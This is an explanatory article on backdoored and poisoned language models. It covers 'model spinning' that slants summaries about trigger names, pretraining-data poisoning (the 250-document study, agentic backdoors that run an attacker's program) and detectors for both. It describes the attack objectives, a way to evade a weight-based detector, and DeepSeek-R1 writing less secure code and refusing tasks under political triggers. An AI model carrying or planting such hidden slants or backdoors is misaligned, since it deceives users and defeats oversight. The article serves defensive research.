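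The US order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 apparently concerned a jailbreak too. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government's letter gave no details, and Anthropic replied that the model's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Both could be right, since even the best available safeguard can fail. Without details, outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreak was universal or worked on only a few requests.

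No order could withdraw a model whose weights are public. AISI found that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the classifiers, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that others hold. Models distilled from a guarded one may also lack its safeguards. AISI therefore sees strong safeguards on the most capable models as a way to delay misuse while defenders prepare. In December 2025, it estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

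## A model trained to slant its text about chosen names

An attacker can also change what a model writes for its ordinary users, without evading access limits. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, gave the first detailed account of a compromised model that writes propaganda. The model works normally unless its input contains a name chosen by the attacker. In that case it still performs its task, but its text takes the tone the attacker wants or supports a claim the attacker chose. They call this *model spinning*, after the "spin" of political campaigns.

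### A slant inside a correct answer

Most earlier backdoors made a model give a fixed, wrong output whenever the trigger appeared, so anyone who knew the right answer could notice the error. Spinning relies on tasks with many acceptable answers. For example, two careful people who summarise the same article will write different summaries, and one may be kinder to its subject than the other.

Suppose an article reports that Norvane, an invented company, has recalled 12,000 heaters after three of them caught fire, that it is offering full refunds, and that its shares fell 4%. Two possible summaries are:

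- Norvane has recalled 12,000 heaters after three fires, and its shares have fallen 4%.
- Norvane is giving full refunds to everyone who bought one of 12,000 recalled heaters.

Both summaries are accurate. A model trained to favour Norvane would write the second kind about Norvane and the first kind about its competitors. Someone who read only the Norvane summary would find no error in it, and could detect the bias only by comparing it with the article or with many summaries about other companies.

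An attacker can't slant a model's output this way when the task has a single right answer. In a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, for example, a backdoor can only cause wrong labels.

The trigger is a name that appears in ordinary news, so the attacker doesn't need to write the article or alter the user's request. This makes spinning more practical than a backdoor with a secret code word, which someone has to type in. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe two ways to use a spun model. The attacker can run their own and post its output on social media to sway readers, or can compromise other people's models by slipping the spun model or its output into the material used to build them.

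### The training objective

The most direct way to train such a model requires thousands of articles about Norvane, each with a flattering summary. Those summaries don't exist, especially for a new company or politician. In 2021 an attacker could not easily generate them either, because that would have taken a program that wrote flattering summaries, which is what the attacker was trying to build.

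Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore used a second model to score the main model's text during training. The second model could be an ordinary sentiment classifier that anyone can download, which estimates how positive a text is. Training adjusts the main model to score better, a task they call the *meta-task*.

A language model produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picks one. Training works by tracing how small changes in the weights affect the score, and it can't trace them through an abrupt choice between words. At each position, the researchers therefore gave the judge a blend of all the words, which they call a *pseudo-word*, instead of a single word. They made it by averaging the words' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, in proportion to the main model's probabilities. Training can then make "refund" slightly more probable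 than "fire" if that improves the score.

For training material they took ordinary pairs of articles and summaries, found a name that occurred in both, and replaced it with the trigger. Nobody had to write a slanted summary. The complete objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\ell = \alpha\,L_{\text{main}}(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{meta}}(x^*,z) + \frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha\,L_{\text{main}}(x^*,\tilde y) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{meta}}(x,\bar z)\Big]$$

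Here $x$ is an ordinary article and $y$ its summary, while $x^*$ and $\tilde y$ are the same two texts with the trigger name inserted. $L_{\text{main}}$ is large when the model gives the reference summary a low probability. $L_{\text{meta}}$ is large when the judge's output differs from the label the attacker wants. That label is $z$ (say, "positive") for articles with the trigger and its opposite, $\bar z$, for articles without it. The first two terms train the model to summarise ordinary articles well and to slant its summaries of articles that contain the trigger. The bracketed terms train it to stay accurate on articles with the trigger and not to slant its summaries of the others. $c$ sets the weight of the bracketed terms.

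The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between summary quality and slant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried a range of values. With $\alpha$ at 0.99 and $c$ at 4, the summaries were as good as before, but the trigger made almost no difference to how many were positive (41.9% with it and 41.2% without). When they dropped the bracketed terms, the judge rated virtually every summary with the trigger as positive, but those summaries were nonsense and shared almost no words with the reference summaries. For their main summarisation tests, they set $c$ to 4 and used an algorithm that adjusts $\alpha$ automatically.

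### How large the slant was

The researchers trained this slant into models that continue, summarise or translate text. The models were small even for 2021, with 74 million to 140 million parameters in most tests, and each training run took about a day or less on a single graphics card. The researchers tried to make the output positive, negative or toxic, or to make it support a one-word claim such as "success".

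They measured the quality of summaries with ROUGE and of translations with BLEU, which both give higher scores to text that more closely matches the wording of a human reference. They measured the quality of continued text with perplexity, where lower is better. The table compares the original model with the spun model on inputs that contain the trigger.

| Task and chosen slant | Quality score | Share of outputs with the slant |
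|---|---|---|
| Summaries, positive | 41.7 → 40.2 | 41.2% → 65.3% |
| Summaries, toxic | 41.7 → 40.3 | 31.3% → 48.9% |
| Summaries, "success" | 41.7 → 38.8 | 14.6% → 43.4% |
| Continued text, positive | 26.3 → 29.4 | 48.3% → 94.4% |
| German to English, sentiment | 39.4 → 32.1 | 31.2% → 53.6% |
| Russian to English, sentiment | 29.7 → 25.2 | 34.5% → 48.1% |

Summaries lost little quality, but translations lost more, perhaps because the texts were short and changing one word can change the meaning of a sentence. The slant was unreliable, since about a third of the summaries meant to be positive were not. Some articles are too grim for a coherent cheerful summary. The effect also depended on the name, where it appeared in the article, and the kind of text. Across 15 names and phrases, the share of positive summaries rose by 8 to 30 percentage points, but on one large collection of news articles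 it rose by only 2.5 points.

These numbers probably overstate how well the attack works. The model was trained to satisfy the same classifier that measured the slant, so a high score may partly reflect words that this classifier happens to score highly. Few readers would mistake some of the published output for neutral reporting. One continued text, about three short paragraphs of news about a lion, uses "fantastic" repeatedly, and a summary of a similar story begins with "A badass lion".

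The quality scores don't measure truth either. One model, trained to slant its summaries to support the claim "disaster", wrote that an escaped lion was wrecking a tourist's life. The human summary contains nothing like this. The slanted summary still matched its wording better (50.0) than the original model's did (47.6), so an operator monitoring only this score would have seen an improvement.

The spun models also did not always behave normally without the trigger. On a collection of patents, the share of positive summaries without the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, presumably because the last term of the objective pushes ordinary text in the opposite direction. Such a drop would be a clue that someone had tampered with the model.

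The slant also survived, in weaker form, when the researchers passed it on to other people's models. They used a spun model to write about 80,000 summaries and added them to a clean training set, where they made up 28% of the mixture. A model trained on this mixture gave positive summaries 12.5 points more often when the trigger appeared. Poisoning a commercial model's training data is a different problem, because an outsider could hardly supply more than a tiny fraction of it. When a victim instead took a spun model and trained it further on clean data, between 3.6 and 6.4 points of the slant remained.

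### The method since 2021

Attackers now have little need for pseudo-words, because they can ask a capable model to write the slanted examples. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 100 questions about a real public figure with consistently negative answers, and 100 questions on other subjects with mixed answers. They trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these examples, then asked each model 100 new questions about the person and 100 on other subjects. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 (very negative) to 5.

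| Model | Average rating, chosen person | Average rating, other subjects | Negative answers about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 73% |

This is a strong effect for 200 examples. However, it comes from comparing the person with other subjects, and a better comparison would be with the same model's answers about that person before the training. In a separate audit of models without this training, Min and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 was already consistently negative about the same figure, so some of that model's gap may have existed before the training.

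*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who builds a model, publishes it on a sharing site such as Hugging Face and waits for others to adopt it. Such an attacker can slant as much of the training data as they like. In more than 1,000 evaluations, both specific words and whole topics worked as triggers, and the models kept most of their general ability. Topics were generally better than specific words at triggering negative text, but neither reliably triggered positive text. On this evidence, it's easier to make a model disparage a competitor than praise the attacker.

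### Finding the trigger in a finished model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a way to detect spinning that needs only the ability to send text to a model. The defender lists names that someone might want the model to slant its text about. A program inserts each name into many test articles and compares the summaries with those of the original articles. It turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far apart the two lists are. If the model has not been spun, changing a name should change the summary only slightly. If one name causes unusually large changes, the method marks the model as spun.

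The detection method was tested on three models trained to slant their text about the trigger "Twitter", with the names of 40 large companies as candidate triggers. It identified the trigger and the slanted models. It also flagged "Facebook", probably because the slant had spread to a name with a similar meaning.

The defender must guess the right name in advance and rerun all the test articles for each guess. Testing more names also produces more false alarms. The threshold is about 2.24 standard deviations above the typical change, so if the changes for names that aren't triggers followed a normal distribution, about 1 in 80 of those names would exceed it by chance. A list of 40 names would then produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, and a list of 10,000 would produce about 125. An attacker can also train the model to keep its summaries with and without the trigger similar,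 but that weakens the slant.

A defender who has the model's weights can search without a list. Microsoft's red team for AI developed a scanner for this, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It turns training data extraction into a defence. A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The text that comes out often includes poisoned examples, trigger and all. The scanner looks for strings that keep recurring, cuts them into candidate triggers and gives each candidate $x$ a score:

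$$\text{score}(x) = w_1 A(x) + w_2 E(x) + w_3 D(x)$$

Here $A$, $E$ and $D$ are three measurements, each averaged over a set of ordinary test prompts, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each one counts. All three are small when the candidate affects the model as a trigger would:

- $A$ is small when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt that follows it.
- $E$ is small when the candidate makes the model unusually certain of its next words.
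- $D$ is small when the answer the model would otherwise have given becomes improbable.

The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't have to reconstruct the whole trigger phrase, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat one hostile sentence, and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about 5% of the time. Someone who scans a public collection of thousands of models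 needs a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it can't examine a model that is available only through an API. The first limit matters most for spinning. A slanted summary has to follow the article, so the model can't ignore the rest of its input, and it can still word each sentence in many ways. Two of the three signals should therefore be weaker. The final check also needs a measure of the bad behaviour. Microsoft built measures for repeated sentences and insecure code, but a defender would have to build another for slant.

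The scanner also depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples, which it may not do when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a partial test on a model whose trigger was obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book title that would not itself have triggered the hidden behaviour. They used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure, so the result casts doubt on whether the scanner works for topic triggers but does not refute it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the bad behaviour and tried to find the situation that caused it. Their methods succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

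Other detectors have a similar gap. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model's output as it is generated and stops it after ten consecutive tokens that each had a probability above 99%. This hardly slows the model down, and a customer can do it through any API that reveals those probabilities. The paper illustrates the danger with a question about a politician, which is the situation that spinning exploits. But in the experiments every poisoned example had the same target text, such as a fixed computer command, and the model becomes so certain of that text because training repeats it. A model that slants a different article each time has no such text to memorise.

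*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that searches for the trigger in a model's weights without running the model. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with well under a billion parameters. Khilar also trained eight models with a penalty designed to evade the method. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights, but no longer in the overall ranking. An attacker who knows how the method ranks candidates can therefore evade it, and Khilar leaves that problem open.

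The method closest to the slant itself comes from Min and colleagues. They ask several models the same question six times each and group the answers by meaning. If a share $P(C_i)$ of a model's answers falls into group $C_i$, the spread of its answers is

$$-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

This is 0 when all six answers mean the same thing. With natural logarithms it is about 0.45 when one of the six differs, so the limit of 0.3 in practice requires all six to agree. The method then flags the model if its answer also differs sharply from those of the other models. An audit of five models on twelve sensitive topics produced flags on nine.

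Those flags are hard to interpret. The method flagged OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, for presenting cautious approaches to climate policy as undermining its urgency. Ordinary training data could produce that slant, and Min and colleagues state that a flag is a reason to look closer, not evidence of intent. The method would also miss a slant that the other models share, and like the 2021 method, it only covers topics the auditor has thought of.

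Das and colleagues tested two ways of removing a suspected backdoor without knowing its trigger. One trains the model further so that its internal states change more smoothly from layer to layer. The other compares the suspect model's next word with that of a trusted model, and uses the trusted model's word when the suspect model's confidence seems far too high. Both reduced the slant, but they either substantially weakened the model's general ability or required a lot of extra computation. A company that already has a trusted model may find it simpler to use that model instead.

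### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

Researchers slanted all of these models. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports the best-known finding about a model that millions of people could use. CrowdStrike tested code written by DeepSeek-R1, running the model from its published weights so that no filter on DeepSeek's own service could interfere. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied one line of the system prompt, which named the kind of organisation the code was for and sometimes a place or group. These details were irrelevant to the tasks.

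Without such an addition, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure for a Western open model in the same test was 16%, according to Lawfare, so DeepSeek-R1 was about as secure as its competitors. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike also found that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

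Each model gave 30,250 answers across 121 versions of the system prompt, with five attempts at each task, but only 250 for each version. The 27.2% figure is therefore 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent and the baseline also came from 250 answers, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, we would expect a few such gaps even if the words had no effect. But chance is a poor explanation because the significant results clustered around subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

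A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. A person checked its judgments on 85 answers, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of them. Random mistakes at that rate would tend to shrink the measured difference. Mistakes could inflate it only if the judge was more likely to call code vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet.

So the effect is probably real, but it doesn't show that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires of AI services, may have given names such as "Uyghurs" negative associations that spilled over into unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spillover *emergent misalignment* and have seen it elsewhere, when training a model to behave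 badly in one narrow way made it behave badly in others.

The size of the effect also fits an accident better than a plan. Someone who wanted to sabotage Tibetan control systems would have little use for a backdoor that left nearly three quarters of the code secure. Researchers who plant such backdoors on purpose get much larger changes. Microsoft's scanner counts a trigger for insecure code only if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities, so it would not have flagged DeepSeek-R1.

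Another CrowdStrike finding is better evidence of deliberate training. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after fully planning the task in its reasoning. There was no filter outside the model, so the refusals must come from its weights. A company subject to Chinese law has an obvious motive to train a model to refuse such requests. But users can see a refusal, unlike a slant or a security flaw, and here the model's own developer would have been responsible for it.

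There seems to be no confirmed case of a deployed model that someone secretly trained to slant its text about a chosen name. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because current detectors are poorly suited to this kind of backdoor. Attackers also might not bother, since anyone who controls a product's system prompt can slant its answers with a sentence or two, as someone did to Grok in 2025, without any training. Spinning makes more sense for an attacker who has no access to the product but can get others to adopt a model, because the slant is in the weights and there is no written instruction to find.

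### Effects on readers

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test whether their slanted summaries influenced readers. They left such studies to future work, noting that the effect of propaganda is very hard to measure. Later experiments tested slanted models on people, but none of these models had a hidden trigger.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others were shown suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed, and the researchers had set up the model to favour one side. Another 500 people then judged the posts. Participants with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for its side, and in a survey afterwards their own views leaned that way too. Most had not noticed the assistant's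 bias.

GPT-3 was weak by current standards, and it suggested only fragments of sentences. But these participants were putting an opinion into their own words, which may affect people more than reading does.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, talk to a version of ChatGPT with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. In one task the participants formed opinions on unfamiliar subjects such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. In another they played a mayor dividing money between public services. After about five exchanges on average, members of both parties had moved towards the model's side compared with those who used the neutral version, even when that side opposed their own. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

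People are probably easier to influence on obscure subjects than on well-known politicians, about whom their opinions are firmer. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

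Those models argued a case at length, with one person at a time. A spun model would more often just leave the fires out of a summary, and one such summary would presumably have a much smaller effect than a whole conversation. But a voter who talks to a campaign's chatbot can see which side it's on and discount what it says, while someone who asks for a news summary has no reason to discount it and may read hundreds of them in a year.

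## Poisoned documents in training data

An outsider can also influence a model by publishing text that its developer later collects for training. In model spinning, the attacker chooses the training objective and can adjust it until the slant appears. Someone who posts text on the web, by contrast, doesn't know whether the developer will collect it, how much other text will dilute it, or what further training the model will get.

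Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model to write vulnerable code using ten poisoned examples, in about an hour and for less than $100. Because she controlled the training herself, she could be sure that the model would be trained on all ten.

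### From a web page to a model

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, it learns from smaller sets of instructions, conversations and refusals, which turn it into an assistant. Developers tend to choose the post-training data carefully and keep it private, so an outsider has a better chance of getting documents into the pretraining data. Much of that data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text from those pages and discard text that looks duplicated or poorly written.

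Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that an outsider adds to someone else's page, such as a comment, would survive this process. They multiplied the probability that a page has comments, the probability that text extraction keeps the added text, and the probability that the page then passes the filters:

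$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

By their estimate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final training data would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. They worked with saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so the estimate leaves out any protection against automated posting that isn't visible in a saved copy. It also depends on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Placing text in online adverts failed completely, because that text doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract.

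### The assumption of a fixed share

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They tried to teach the models four behaviours. Three had a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could expose a private system prompt), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a preference for one product over another or for a false fact over a true one, had no trigger.

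After post-training, every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests was still measurable. Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

Poisoning 0.1% of a training set takes 100 million tokens if the set has 100 billion tokens, and a billion if it has a trillion. If attackers must poison a fixed share, larger models are therefore harder to poison, because they train on more text. Zhang and colleagues still thought 0.1% was practical, because earlier work estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of one open training set. Those edits would affect a little under 0.3% of the set. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer collection that Graf and colleagues examined, so the same edits would affect about 0.004% of its documents. If success depends on the poisoned share, adding more web text makes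 this attack much less effective.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't test that assumption, because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a direct test of data poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

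The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a certain keyword. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the keyword at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for random text. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack did not work reliably on any of them. The poisoned documents contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data for a model with $P$ parameters, that is

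$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20P}$$

Poisoned text makes up 420,000 of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens, or 0.0035%, and 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned documents the attack would have needed for each model if it had required the same share of the training data as in the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
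|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

At the 0.1% share that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. A risk estimate based on a fixed share would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds for this behaviour, and the error would have grown with model size.

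"Near-constant" is a fair description, though 250 was the lowest number tested that worked, not an exact threshold. According to Anthropic's charts, the smallest model learned the behaviour later and more weakly than the others from 250 poisoned documents, but the four sizes were hard to tell apart with 500. In the runs with half or double the ordinary text, the behaviour appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

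Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Ordinary text also never contains the keyword, which probably helps the attacker, because even training on a lot of it teaches the model little about other ways to respond to the keyword.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in other tests too. In one, the researchers trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In the fine-tuning tests, though, the attacker could place examples directly in the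 post-training data, which an outsider normally can't do.

### What the gibberish test leaves open

No reader would mistake gibberish for an ordinary answer, so it doesn't count as manipulated output. A website owner might use a backdoor that produces gibberish to stop models from reading their pages, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to slant an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers thought this behaviour unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models.

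The models were also small. Commercial developers train much larger ones on trillions of tokens, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor those. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* claims that 250 documents can backdoor a model "of any size", which goes beyond the evidence. AISI limits the claim to the models it tested.

Souly and colleagues did not post-train the models they had backdoored to produce gibberish. They continued pretraining on clean text for the models backdoored to switch to German, and the backdoor gradually weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training, but three comparisons were too few to find a pattern.

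Anthropic also argues that producing enough documents is easier for an attacker than getting any chosen text into the training data. The study skipped that second step by adding the documents directly.

### Harmful actions and later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the program at any time without altering the model again.

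The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string of symbols, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other is a file path that includes a particular company's name and could already be on that company's computers. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The agent was tested after all post-training, and 0.1% of its pretraining tokens had been poisoned.

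| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. For the largest model with the file path, the rate was 92.0% after the first of three stages and 92.7% after the last. The agents almost never issued the command when the trigger was absent.

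Taking the best of 32 attempts is a generous measure, since a 92.7% rate is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. Hu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that takes over a computer, but would be less so for a biased sentence in a summary.

These results also required a lot of poisoned text. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of the length used in the experiments. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the exact figures are not reliable.

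The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. A harmful action that has to survive post-training therefore seems to need far more poisoned data than gibberish does. But Hu and colleagues did not test the file path, the more effective trigger at 0.1%, with so few documents.

An attacker who wants to influence readers might care more about planting preferences in a model than planting commands. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model assigned a higher probability to the favoured company's version of a sentence in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so the largest model kept less than 15% of the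 effect. The smallest model kept about 40%.

Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different data and post-training, so it is unclear whether such a preference would last in a commercial model. Both measured which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, and a small shift in those probabilities may not change the answer a user sees.

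The harmful commands survived better in larger models, while the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more. This may be because post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which pull a general preference back towards normal, but few texts that contain the trigger.

The constant-number result doesn't hold for every kind of poison either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on ordinary-looking short answers that carried a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom. In their tests with 5,000 and 10,000 examples, the share of poisoned examples mattered, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This attack suits someone who supplies a whole dataset to a developer better than someone who can alter scattered web pages.

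### What each defence can detect

| Defence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on the text | Gibberish, abusive text, unusual formats | False or slanted claims in ordinary prose |
| Provenance records | Text from pages that outsiders can change | Poison from a source the developer trusts |
| Tests after training | Behaviour that the testers know how to provoke | Behaviour with an unknown trigger |
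| Checks on an agent's actions | Dangerous commands, whatever the trigger | Slanted text |

Filters work better against gibberish like that in the 250-document study than against persuasive text. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Ordinary quality filters score each page as a whole, so one added paragraph may hardly change the result. The most effective poisoned text in the agent study read like routine technical writing.

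In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones and tested several filters that look for unusual text. Most filter settings caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best setting still missed more than half. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) warns that harmless-looking examples can pass content checks and still weaken a model's safeguards.

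Draganov and colleagues gave the defender unrealistic help. In one test they told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what it favoured, and in another they had a model paraphrase every answer. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped the attack, although some of the filters stopped simpler attacks.

If a small fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter also has to catch nearly all of them. One that catches 90% would leave 250 out of 2,500. It would still make the attacker place ten times as many documents, which takes more work and is more likely to be noticed.

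Provenance records show where each document came from and when the developer collected it. The developer can use them to give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or to treat comments separately from the main article, though the records don't show whether a claim is false. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. If a developer later discovers poison, the records can help locate other text from the same source. Deleting the poisoned text from the dataset won't undo what the model has already learned from it, so the developer may have to train again from scratch.

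Tests on the finished model don't depend on finding the poisoned text, but ordinary tests of ability don't reveal the poisoning. In the agent study, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Draganov and colleagues tried direct questions and automated interrogation, which sometimes revealed the hidden preference but worked less well when the preference needed a trigger. Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed responses, so it may detect the agent's backdoor, which nearly always produced the same command, better than it detects a hidden preference.

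Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data to test whether poison survives the whole training process. These tests would help show how model size affects poisoning, because outside researchers can't afford to pretrain models as large as commercial ones.

An operator can also check an agent's commands before they run and require a person's approval for risky ones. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, because the agent has to issue the harmful command no matter what triggered it. These checks don't help when a model quietly recommends one company over another, because there is no command to check.

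Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is an advantage if the defender can recognise the poison, but Draganov and colleagues' fully informed filters failed, which suggests that inspecting the data won't always be enough.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a commercial model

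No developer appears to have confirmed that someone deliberately poisoned the pretraining data of a deployed commercial model. The security site 0DIN claimed a real case involving DeepSeek's R1, saying the model had learned from public text written to get around safeguards. DeepSeek does not seem to have confirmed this, and a model's odd behaviour alone can't show which text caused it.

TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes an online movement that wants to fill future training data with misleading material, partly to protest against the use of creative work without permission. The article reports no success against a commercial model. Chatbots have also cited sites linked to the pro-Russian Pravda network, but these citations don't show that the sites' text affected training, because a chatbot can find sites by searching the web while it answers.

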